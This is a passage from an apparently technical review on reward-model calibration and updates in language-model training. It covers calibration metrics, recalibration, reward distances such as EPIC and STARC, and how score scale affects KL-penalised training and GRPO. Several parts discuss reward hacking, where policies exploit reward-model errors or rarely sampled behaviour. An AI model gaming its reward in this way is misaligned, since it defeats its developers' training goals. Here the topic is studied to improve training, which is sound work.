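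### Recent measurements on reward models

*RewardUQ* covers the widest range of model sizes. The team started from general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion, trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, and tested on the original RewardBench. The paper tests four methods: an ensemble of 20 small scoring heads, an ensemble of eight sets of added weights, a model that randomly switches off some of its internal units at test time, and a statistical estimate of the uncertainty in a final linear layer.

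ECE was mostly below 0.10. Among the models shown in detail, the smaller one gave more probabilities near 50% and was slightly overconfident when its probabilities were further from 50%. These results are probably better than a developer would get from a model tuned only for accuracy, because the team discarded training settings whose ECE exceeded 0.05 on about 1,000 validation pairs. That limit was stricter than it looks, because with ten bins from 0% to 100%, chance alone would contribute about 0.02 at that sample size.

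Thies and colleagues measured calibration for Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt has four responses, so they extended the Bradley-Terry formula to give each response a probability of being the best. The usual calculation exponentiates the four scores and divides each result by their sum, so scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The formula in the paper's appendix omits the exponentials and would turn the same scores into 100%, 50%, 0% and −50%, so the team presumably exponentiated the scores first.

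The paper pools all four probabilities from every prompt into ten bins and leaves out the ties domain. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, strongest for safety and staying on topic and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. The paper suggests that confidence is less informative in mathematics because a small mistake can make an answer completely wrong. The label errors that Land and Bikel suspect in precise instruction following may also weaken the correlation there.

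Part of the correlation is probably arithmetic, because if two models are equally confident and both overconfident throughout, the more accurate one must have the smaller calibration gap. Pooled ECE also doesn't measure whether a model ranks better responses higher, since a model that gives each of the four responses 25% has an ECE of zero.

The labels used in training affect calibration too. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry models either on the share of annotators who preferred each response or on the majority's choice. They used about 8,000 comparisons from the MultiPref dataset and tested the models on RewardBench and on PPE-P, the preference part of another public benchmark.

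| Training labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator shares | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| Majority choice | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |

Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. On PPE-P, the majority-trained model ranked responses better than chance, but its Brier score was above 0.25, so its probabilities were less accurate than a constant 50% prediction. It did better than the share-trained model on RewardBench, perhaps because more of those pairs have a clearly correct answer. A developer who had checked calibration only on RewardBench would have missed the model's overconfidence on PPE-P.

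The evidence on very small datasets comes from simulated control tasks rather than language models. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained small networks on 68 comparisons and let each method choose 60 of them. Roughly 5% to 15% of the synthetic labels were wrong. Their method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a probability distribution over a reduced set of parameters and updates it using only the newest comparison, while the competing methods retrain on all the data so far.

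PreferenceEKF had the lowest ECE, but an ensemble of five networks had a lower Brier score. This calibration test covered one task with three random seeds, so it is weak evidence for either method. The synthetic labels also followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which real annotators' choices may not follow. When Zhou and Biyik trained on labels from crowdsourced annotators, none of the methods predicted preferences well.

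### When ranking is enough and when it isn't

For best-of-N selection, where a system generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, a reward model only has to rank the responses correctly. Doubling every score would leave the choice unchanged. Some policy-training algorithms also rescale scores, which can remove the effect of a uniform change. Neither *RewardUQ* nor Thies and colleagues trained a policy, so their results don't show that better calibration produces a better policy.

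Fang and colleagues trained policies and scored their responses with a larger reward model. The share-trained and majority-trained models performed similarly in best-of-N selection, but in policy training the majority-trained model's results deteriorated quickly. This suggests that a reward model that performs well in best-of-N selection won't necessarily work well for training a policy. It doesn't establish that calibration caused the difference, because a third model, which predicted an average and a variance for each score, also deteriorated, even though its PPE-P Brier score of 0.242 was nearly as good as the share-trained model's.

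Calibration matters more when a developer uses the probabilities directly. Suppose the developer accepts a reward model's predictions when its confidence is above 90% and sends the other pairs to people. In the 1,000-pair example, average confidence in the top bin is 96%, so the developer would expect about 4% of the accepted predictions to be wrong, but 14% are. If an update doubles the margins, more pairs will skip human review even though the model is no more accurate.

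The members of an ensemble also need comparable scales. If one member's margins are twice as large as the others', it has twice the influence on the average score. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an ensemble to represent disagreement between people. If 30% of annotators prefer one response to another, 30% of the reward functions should score it higher. A single score can represent that disagreement only through a smaller margin.

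A developer who only wants to label the pairs whose predictions are closest to 50% doesn't need calibrated probabilities, because rescaling all margins by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. But a prediction can be close to 50% because people disagree about the pair or because the model was trained on too little similar data, and new labels can correct the model only in the second case. Methods that estimate how much a label would improve the model need to distinguish these cases, so errors in the estimated uncertainty can waste labels.

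Conservative training uses uncertainty to avoid rewarding responses that the reward model can't score reliably, for example by subtracting a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each score. In best-of-N selection, Fang and colleagues got better results when they ranked responses by a low estimate of their reward than by the average. The penalty needs to be large enough to remove unreliable rewards without discouraging good but unfamiliar responses.

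For this use, the developer also has to check the uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* computes upper and lower limits for each preference probability and counts an error when the observed frequency in a bin falls outside the average limits. A model could avoid all such errors by always giving limits of 0% and 100%, so the framework also counts how often a model is confidently right and confidently wrong.

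## How calibration is lost over successive updates and how it is restored

A single calibration measurement can't show whether an update caused the miscalibration, because the reward model may have been miscalibrated from the start. To find out, a developer can measure the calibration of every version on every batch and arrange the results like the accuracy table.

ECE alone doesn't work well in these cells, because it ignores the direction of the errors. Average confidence minus accuracy is more useful. It is positive if the model is overconfident and negative if it is underconfident. Here is a constructed example, in percentage points:

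| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0 | +6 | +9 |
| Version 2 | +2 | 0 | +7 |
| Version 3 | +3 | +5 | +1 |

Each version is nearly calibrated on its newest batch and overconfident on the others. Subtracting the diagonal from the last row, as for backward transfer, gives +3 and +5, so later updates added four points of overconfidence on average. Each cell has 500 votes, which gives each gap a standard error of about two points, so the +3 is weak evidence by itself.

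A small gap can also hide large errors in opposite directions. Suppose batch 1 consists of four equal slices:

| Slice of batch 1 | Accuracy, version 1 → 3 | Average confidence, version 1 → 3 | Gap, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 72% → 72% | 72% → 80% | +8 |
| Refusals | 85% → 70% | 85% → 84% | +14 |
| Mathematics | 78% → 80% | 77% → 70% | −10 |
| Following instructions | 75% → 66% | 75% → 67% | +1 |

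On everyday chat, the margins grew but the model forgot nothing. The loss on refusals is the most dangerous because accuracy fell 15 points while confidence barely fell. On mathematics, the model became underconfident, which could happen if new labels conflict with old ones and shrink the margins. On following instructions, accuracy fell nine points but the model remained calibrated, so the problem would show only in the accuracy table. The developer should also record ECE for each slice, since calibration errors can cancel within a slice too.

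Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy point out that reward models can become miscalibrated when people's preferences drift, so calibration can get worse even without an update. To separate this drift from damage done by an update, the developer can collect new votes on old pairs and score the current and earlier versions of the model on those same votes.

No published study appears to have tracked the calibration of a single language-model reward model over several rounds of updates. Nie and colleagues report only accuracy for Meta's reward models, although they could have computed calibration from the same scores. Zhou and Biyik come closest with their small reward networks, but they used a single test set and had no earlier batches to test. The main evidence therefore comes from other kinds of model.

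### Coverage and what it means for a preference pair

In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned five language models from the Pythia, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on eight sequences of tasks. They trained small added weight matrices on 10,000 examples per task. Two sequences rotated through standard tests of language understanding. The other six moved from general questions to law, medicine or code, through increasingly hard exam questions, through news topics, or through a mixture of these.

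The main measure is coverage, which comes from conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of plausible answers instead of one. The method uses held-out examples to find a threshold that the model's probability for the correct answer reaches on 90% of them. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose probability reaches that threshold. Coverage is the share of test questions whose correct answer is in the set, and it should be about 90% as long as neither the model nor the kind of question changes. An update changes the model's probabilities, so the old threshold may no longer give 90% coverage.

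Suppose the prediction set for a preference pair includes each response to which the reward model assigns a probability of at least 20%. If the model assigns 85% to response A and 15% to response B, the set contains only A. If it assigns 70% to A, the set contains both. The set misses the annotator's choice only if the model assigns more than 80% to the other response, which means a margin below −1.39. Coverage is therefore the share of margins above −1.39, while accuracy is the share above zero.

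In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, this threshold gives 93.2% coverage. If an update doubled every margin, coverage would fall to about 84%, but accuracy would stay at 68.2%. Coverage above the target is also a calibration error, because it means the model is underconfident and the sets contain both responses too often.

### How much coverage the models lost

Across the seven sequences with fixed answer choices, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4. Shihab and colleagues report that coverage loss averaged 3.4 times accuracy loss, although the rounded figures in their main table give an average ratio of about 4.1. The ratio is sensitive to small differences in accuracy loss. For the same coverage loss, it is a third higher when accuracy falls by three points than when it falls by four. In the most extreme case, coverage for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model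 fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

Methods that protected accuracy were much less effective at protecting coverage. On the mixed sequence, plain fine-tuning lowered the same Llama model's accuracy by 8.3 points and its coverage by 33.1 points. Replaying 5% of the earlier examples reduced the accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points. If reward models behave similarly, a developer who uses replay still has to check calibration even when accuracy has barely fallen.

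The size of these losses probably won't carry over to reward models. With a threshold below 50%, the set for a preference pair always includes the response that the model favours, so coverage can't fall below accuracy. A reward model with 74% accuracy and 90% coverage could lose at most 16 points of coverage without also forgetting.

In one of the paper's runs, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model's coverage on MNLI fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after it trained on an unrelated task, the sentiment of film reviews. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The drop wasn't forgetting, because the model had not yet trained on MNLI. Its accuracy there was 30%, compared with 33% for guessing. When a model is guessing among three answers, its probabilities may all lie close together, so a small shift can move many of them across the threshold.

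In the same run, the model did lose coverage on tasks it had learned. Coverage on recognising paraphrases fell from 0.99 to 0.67 after training on the next task, then returned to 0.99 after training on the one after that. By the end of the run, average coverage over all six tasks was 0.93, slightly above the target. Yet the paper reports an average loss of 15 points over three runs of the same model and task sequence. It also reports that such averages usually vary by only one to three points between runs, so the 15-point loss is hard to reconcile with this run's final coverage.

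### Does a shift in scores explain the loss?

Shihab and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's probabilities more than it changes which answer it ranks first. To test this, they compared the distribution of the model's scores for correct answers before and after each training step in the Pythia run. The size of the shift in this distribution explained 89% of the variation in coverage change, while the change in accuracy explained 18%.

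The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks, because some correlation was inevitable. The shift is the largest difference between the old and new cumulative distributions at any threshold. The change in coverage is the difference between the same distributions at one particular threshold, so it can never be larger than the shift, as the paper proves. The figures also come from one model on one sequence and include tasks the model had not yet learned.

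The 18% is more informative because it shows that accuracy was a poor guide to coverage in this run. A reward-model developer can do an equivalent check by plotting the distribution of margins for each slice before and after an update. The plot shows changes in both accuracy and coverage without depending on a single threshold.

### Other evidence on updates and confidence

In image classification, older tasks tend to have the worst calibration. Yun, Choi and Han (*MT-CC*, 2026) trained a classifier on ten groups of classes in turn, keeping a small set of earlier images. After the last group, the gap between confidence and accuracy was generally larger for earlier groups. The effect would probably be smaller in a reward model, which has no new classes to confuse with old ones.

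*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a language model learns from a teacher that scores the model's own answers. The teacher was the same model with extra information, such as a worked solution. The paper concludes that "capability preservation does not guarantee calibration preservation". An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on software tool use and then chemistry had an ECE of 0.513 and an accuracy of 46.2% in chemistry. The ECE was 0.486 after training on chemistry alone and 0.587 for the original model. These results show that this kind of training leaves a model very overconfident, but they can't establish that a later update damaged calibration on an earlier subject, because the test covered only the subject trained last.

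Another result concerns earlier abilities, though it mixes forgetting with calibration loss. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model facts about fictional authors, then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With ordinary fine-tuning, the Brier score for the model's stated confidence worsened by 14.7 points on a 100-point scale, but accuracy also fell by 13.9 points, which could account for most of the change. With their own method, which takes smaller training steps when the loss is high, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points but the Brier score still worsened by 9.1, so the model's confidence probably became less reliable as well.

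### Recalibrating after an update

Recalibration changes how a developer converts the reward model's margins into probabilities, without changing the model's weights. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides every margin by one number, T, chosen to minimise log loss on held-out votes. For preference pairs, T is 1 divided by the fitted slope b. In the 1,000-pair example, T is about 1.64, so an assigned probability of 90% becomes 79%.

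*WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary users' conversations, also adds a constant to the scaled margin before converting it to a probability. For a plain preference pair, the constant should be zero, because otherwise the probability that the first response is better and the probability that the second is better wouldn't add up to 100%.

Recalibration needs votes from old batches as well as new ones. *Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (Li, Piccoli and colleagues, 2024) showed this in an early study of image and video-game classifiers. It proposed replayed calibration, which keeps some validation examples from every earlier task and recalibrates on them together with the newest ones. On satellite images, a classifier trained with ordinary replay had an ECE of 11.1%. Fitting a multiplier and offset for each class on the newest images alone raised the ECE to 15.1%,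 while fitting them on earlier images as well lowered it to 4.7%. *T-CIL* (2025) also found that a temperature fitted only to new image classes calibrated a model poorly on old and new classes together.

Li and colleagues left the fitted temperature in place while the classifier trained on the next task, so it affected accuracy too. In one experiment on everyday images, adding a temperature coincided with a fall in accuracy from 40% to 23%, although a temperature can't change a finished model's predicted classes. The developer of a reward model can avoid this effect on later training by storing the temperature separately and applying it only when computing probabilities.

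Shihab and colleagues compared several ways to recalibrate the 8-billion-parameter Llama model after the mixed sequence:

| Recalibration method | Remaining coverage loss |
|---|---|
| None, old thresholds kept | 33.1 points |
| One threshold, fitted to the newest task | 12.8 points |
| A separate temperature for each task | 11.4 points |
| One threshold, fitted to all tasks together | 5.6 points |
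| A separate threshold for each task, 200 examples each | 1.8 points |
| A separate threshold for each task, 1,000 fresh examples each | 1.1 points |

Even the threshold from the newest task removed more than half of the loss, which suggests that confidence had shifted in a similar direction on many tasks. The pooled threshold did better but guarantees 90% coverage only on average, so coverage could be 98% on half the pairs and 82% on the rest.

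The remaining loss of 1.8 points is close to the smallest that 200 examples can achieve. The true coverage of a threshold set from 200 examples varies by about two points from one sample to another. With only 50 examples per task, the remaining loss was 4.8 points.

The comparison favours thresholds over temperatures, because a threshold directly sets coverage, while a temperature is fitted to make all the probabilities as accurate as possible. A developer who needs the probabilities themselves, for instance to combine several reward models, still needs a temperature or something similar.

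Good coverage also doesn't mean that the model's confident predictions are reliable. Sets containing both responses for every pair would have perfect coverage but no practical use. In the 1,000-pair example, a 20% threshold gives 93.2% coverage, but only 360 pairs get a set with a single response, and annotators disagree with 68 of those predictions, or 19%. A developer who plans to accept these predictions without human review should measure their error rate separately.

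### Why slices need separate temperatures

A single temperature either raises confidence on every slice or lowers it on every slice. Suppose a reward model assigns 90% to its choice on every refusal pair but is right on 75% of them, and assigns 70% on every mathematics pair but is right on 85%. If the slices are the same size, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the model looks calibrated overall. The single temperature that minimises log loss is about 1.4. It lowers confidence on refusals to 83%, which cuts the calibration error there from 15 to 8 points, but it also lowers confidence on mathematics to 65%, which increases the error there from 15 to 20 points. Separate temperatures of 2.0 for refusals and 0.49 for mathematics correct both slices.

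Experiments with image classifiers support this. *DATS* (2025) found that the ideal temperature varied between past tasks and was lower for the most recent ones. Yun and colleagues found that the ideal temperature also rose with the margin between the top two classes, which didn't happen in a classifier trained on all the classes at once. Updates may therefore distort large margins more than small ones. If so, one temperature won't be enough even within a slice, and a reliability diagram for each slice would show this.

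The developer must also be able to tell which slice a new pair belongs to. *DATS* notes that a deployed classifier doesn't know which task an image came from. Similarly, a new prompt given to a reward model has no batch number from an earlier round. Temperatures should therefore depend on something the developer can recognise from the prompt, such as its subject. All responses to a prompt must get the same temperature, or their ranking could change.

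Small slices may have too few votes to fit a reliable temperature. If typical margins are near 1, a slope fitted to 200 votes has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.3, so a slice that needs no correction could easily get one. The developer can use a shared temperature by default and give a slice its own only when the two differ by more than chance would explain.

### What recalibration cannot repair

Temperature scaling never changes the sign of a margin, so it can't restore a forgotten judgement. If accuracy on refusals falls from 85% to 70%, the right temperature brings average confidence to about 70%, but the model still misjudges twice as many pairs as before. If accuracy falls to 40%, the best positive temperature is so large that every prediction is close to 50%. Either correction will greatly improve ECE, so the developer has to read the calibration table alongside the accuracy table.

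*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) makes a similar distinction for developers who replace one language-model judge with another. Recalibration is enough if the new judge's scores have only shifted. If the ranking of items has changed, the developer has to rescore them, and if the new judge's scores no longer distinguish between items, the developer shouldn't use that judge.

Refitting a threshold can't restore rankings either. One table in *Continual Calibration* gives the Llama model's accuracy loss on the mixed sequence as 8 points both before and after the team refitted its thresholds, while another gives the loss after refitting as 1.9 points. Refitting leaves the model's first choice unchanged, so the lower figure is probably a mistake or comes from a run that also used another method.

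### Separate pairs for fitting and testing

Developers need to test a recalibrated model on votes that were not used to recalibrate it. If they set a threshold so that 90% of 200 examples reach it, coverage on those examples will be about 90% by construction, whatever the coverage on new examples. Fitting a temperature also makes calibration look better on the votes used to fit it. This effect is smaller, but it adds up when each of 30 slices gets its own temperature.

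*WildReward* fits its scaling on half of a public test set and measures ECE on the other half. A developer can divide each slice of the legacy set the same way. The split should be by prompt and permanent, as it is for the legacy set itself. If the developer also uses data to decide how to group pairs into slices, they should use separate pairs for that. Yun and colleagues use half of their validation data to learn the groups and the other half to fit the final temperatures.

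The developer should refit the calibration after every update to the reward model, but probably doesn't need to do so at every step of the policy's training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a fixed, calibrated judge scored 25,600 answers from a small Qwen model over 100 training steps. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the Qwen model's true accuracy, even though the answers were changing. The result may not extend to subjective preferences, since the questions had an answer key, or to longer training runs.

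## Comparing old and new reward models on unlabelled responses

A legacy set contains responses from earlier policies, but the updated reward model will score responses from the next policy, where two versions can disagree even if they agree on the legacy set. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, differing only in their random seeds. The largest models predicted people's preferences between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across models. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

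The team sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps during policy training and found that the reward models' rankings agreed less and less, especially when the policy was free to move far from its starting point. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that this is dangerous because training may move the policy towards the responses that a reward model scores unreliably.

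Legacy accuracy also does not measure the size of the scores, which many training algorithms use. A developer can check for both problems without labels by running the old and new versions on the same fresh responses.

### Sampling the responses

The developer takes a few hundred prompts from each important subject, samples perhaps eight responses per prompt from the current policy and eight from each of several earlier ones, and scores them all with both the old and new reward models. The developer should keep the results for each policy separate, because score differences on the current policy's responses will affect the next training run, while those on earlier policies' responses may be signs of forgetting.

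The old and new reward models must score the same stored responses. A policy's responses often become more similar as training goes on, so scores on fresh samples can become less spread out even if the reward model hasn't changed.

The next policy doesn't exist yet, but the developer can approximate it by sampling 64 responses per prompt and keeping the one that the new version scores highest. If the old version ranks many of these poorly, people should read them. Some poor rankings are normal, because picking the highest of 64 scores favours responses that the new version overrates. As with negative flips, a copy of the old version retrained with another seed provides a baseline.

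### Rank correlation within each prompt

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two versions rank the responses to one prompt. For n responses without ties, where d is the difference between a response's two ranks:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With five responses, swapping the top two gives 0.9, and swapping the best with the worst gives −0.6. Swapping the bottom two also gives 0.9, although that wouldn't change which response best-of-N selects, so the developer should also record how often the old and new models agree on the best response.

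The developer computes the correlation for each prompt and averages the results. A low correlation matters less if the scores are almost equal, because tiny changes can reorder the responses. So the developer also needs the score spread, the standard deviation of a version's scores over the responses to one prompt.

### EPIC and STARC

Researchers have developed distances between reward functions that ignore differences with no effect on the best behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) for agents that take a series of actions. Such an agent takes action a in state s, reaches state s′ and receives reward R(s, a, s′). EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form:

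C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Capital letters are random draws from chosen distributions, E is the average over them, and γ is the discount on future rewards. The conversion removes potential shaping, a kind of bonus for reaching a state that the agent effectively pays back on leaving it. EPIC then computes the correlation c between the two converted functions and turns it into the Pearson distance:

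distance = √((1 − c) / 2)

For a single-turn language model, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Nothing follows the response, so γ is zero and the standard form is the response's score minus the average score for that prompt. The developer subtracts each prompt's mean from both versions' scores, pools the results and computes c.

Subtracting each prompt's mean score is essential because Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine the zero point for each prompt. Suppose the old version scores three responses to one prompt as 4, 5 and 6, and three responses to another as −6, −5 and −4. The new version scores the same responses as 6, 5 and 4, and −4, −5 and −6. The correlation between the raw scores is 0.95, although the new version has reversed both rankings. Subtracting the means changes the correlation to −1 and the distance to 1, its maximum.

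| Correlation c | Pearson distance | Pairs that the versions order differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 50% |

The last column assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, so the share is arccos(c) / π. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the versions disagree on about one pair in seven.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison. Each one converts both reward functions to a standard form, divides each by a measure of its size, and then measures the distance between them. One conversion, Value-Adjusted Levelling, uses the average future reward V that some fixed policy would earn from each state:

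C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

In the single-turn case, V(s) is the average score of that policy's responses to the prompt, so this conversion also subtracts the prompt's mean. If the developer measures size and distance by root mean square, the result is √(2 − 2c), which is twice the Pearson distance. For single-turn scores, it therefore makes no practical difference whether the developer uses EPIC or this version of STARC.

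The choice between EPIC and STARC matters when agents act over many steps. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments and measured regret, the reward lost by optimising one function when the other is the true one. EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, and the equivalent STARC distance had 0.86. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that STARC's values take a lot of computation to estimate, and that EPIC becomes unreliable when a sample covers few of the possible transitions between states. A developer who trains agents over long conversations or chains of tool use would face both problems.

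Estimation errors can be large in these settings. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two reward functions whose true distance was zero. The single-turn calculation avoids this error because both versions score the same responses. Two versions that differ only by a constant per prompt therefore get a distance of zero.

### What the guarantees require

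EPIC limits the regret from optimising the wrong reward function:

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true reward function) × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the test sample covers the behaviour of the two optimal policies. If an optimal policy produces some response 1,000 times as often as the sampling policies do, K is at least 1,000. Even with K = 1, a distance of 0.22 gives a regret bound of about 3.6 times the reward function's size, which is too loose to be useful.

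For language models, K could be enormous. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring response, which the current policy might write once in a billion attempts. A few thousand samples would almost certainly not include it.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to show this failure. It matched the true reward everywhere in a maze except near one rarely visited spot, where the reward was higher than at the real goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert policy's movements, yet a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. The distance rose to 0.397 when the team mixed the expert's movements with random ones. This is a good reason to sample from several policies, although no practical mixture will cover every response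 that a language model could learn to write.

STARC has a stronger guarantee. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and the result covers any two policies, not just optimal ones. But the proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, and its constants depend on the environment. Responses of limited length form a finite set, but the set is too large to estimate the distance over all of it.

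Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a bound that depends on how far the policy moves. Let r be the correlation between a proxy reward and the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. With improvements measured in standard deviations:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly as the policy shifts towards behaviour that used to be rare. Suppose r is 0.9 and scores follow the same normal distribution on every prompt. Best-of-16 selection raises the proxy by 1.77 standard deviations with a χ² of 7.3, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.66. For best-of-64, χ² is 31 and the bound falls just below zero, so improvement is not guaranteed.

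In the same study's language-model experiment, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one provided the true reward. Their scores correlated on the starting policy's responses, but training on the proxy without a penalty cut the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2. With a penalty, the true reward rose to between 16.8 and 16.9. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a correlation places no limit on rewards for behaviour that the starting policy never produces.

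EPIC and STARC also ignore scale. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy earns the most, so both give a distance of zero between the original and doubled scores. But language-model training often includes a penalty that makes scale matter.

### How rescaling affects training

Many developers charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually its starting version. The charge is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training maximises the average score minus this charge. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the optimal policy:

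π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one scores a point higher, then at a β of 1 the higher-scoring one gets 73% of their combined probability. Doubling the scores or halving β raises that to 88%. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes nothing, because Z(x) cancels it out.

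An update that doubles the margins weakens the penalty relative to the reward, even if the developer leaves its coefficient β unchanged. The next policy can then move further from the reference and has more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. Multiplying β by the ratio of new to old spread corrects a uniform rescaling. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise set the strength of their penalty in proportion to the standard deviation of the proxy's scores. Adjusting β doesn't work if the spread doubles on one kind of response and stays constant on another, because no single value suits both.

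In Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), by contrast, doubling all the scores leaves the training signal unchanged. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) describes how GRPO samples several responses to a prompt (eight in that study), subtracts their mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation, with the KL penalty as a separate term. Doubling the scores also doubles the standard deviation, so the division cancels the change.

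But dividing by the spread also magnifies small differences. Scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 produce almost the same signal as scores of 1, 2 and 3, and only identical scores produce none. If an update removes a reward model's ability to tell some responses apart, GRPO may train the policy on whatever trivial differences remain. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) uses, subtracts the mean without dividing by the spread, so smaller differences in score produce a weaker signal.

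*MMR1* (2025) argues that prompts with more varied rewards still guarantee larger expected gains under GRPO. This can't be true when the rewards differ only in scale, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which cancels the difference. The claim is more plausible for right-or-wrong rewards, where low variance means that nearly all the responses got the same result.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

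Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the spread of a reward model's scores on the policy's own responses affects how fast the policy learns. Policy-gradient training raises the probability of responses that score above average and lowers the rest. If all the likely responses score nearly the same, the gradient is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. Accuracy doesn't measure this spread, because it depends only on the order in which the reward model ranks responses.

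The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores (the square of their spread) to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof has to show that the gradient starts small and stays small for some time. Another theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. This theorem applies to a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response. The inaccurate model trains the policy faster because it scores one good response far above all the others.

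To test this, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. They put all scores on a common scale.

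| Reward model | Variance on policy's responses | Accuracy on policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

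The squeezed model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

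These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the team built to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the less accurate models stopped improving the true reward sooner and could start to reduce it. Policies trained with accurate models also tended to reach a given true reward while staying closer to the starting policy.

The bottom row of trained models, the most relevant to legacy sets, is for the model that never saw the policy's responses. It had the best accuracy of the five on dataset responses, but the worst accuracy and lowest variance on the policy's own. A developer choosing by accuracy on stored pairs would have picked it, yet Razin and colleagues found that models of this kind were ineffective for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

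High variance isn't enough to raise the true reward either. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. The best reward model also differed between policies, so the developer has to measure variance again whenever the policy changes.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant increases their variance, but it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples, so it is not a remedy. In the team's preliminary tests, rescaling didn't change the pattern of results. Dividing a version's spread on the policy's responses by its spread on a fixed reference set gives a fairer measure than raw spread, because any uniform rescaling cancels out.

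### Falling spread as a warning

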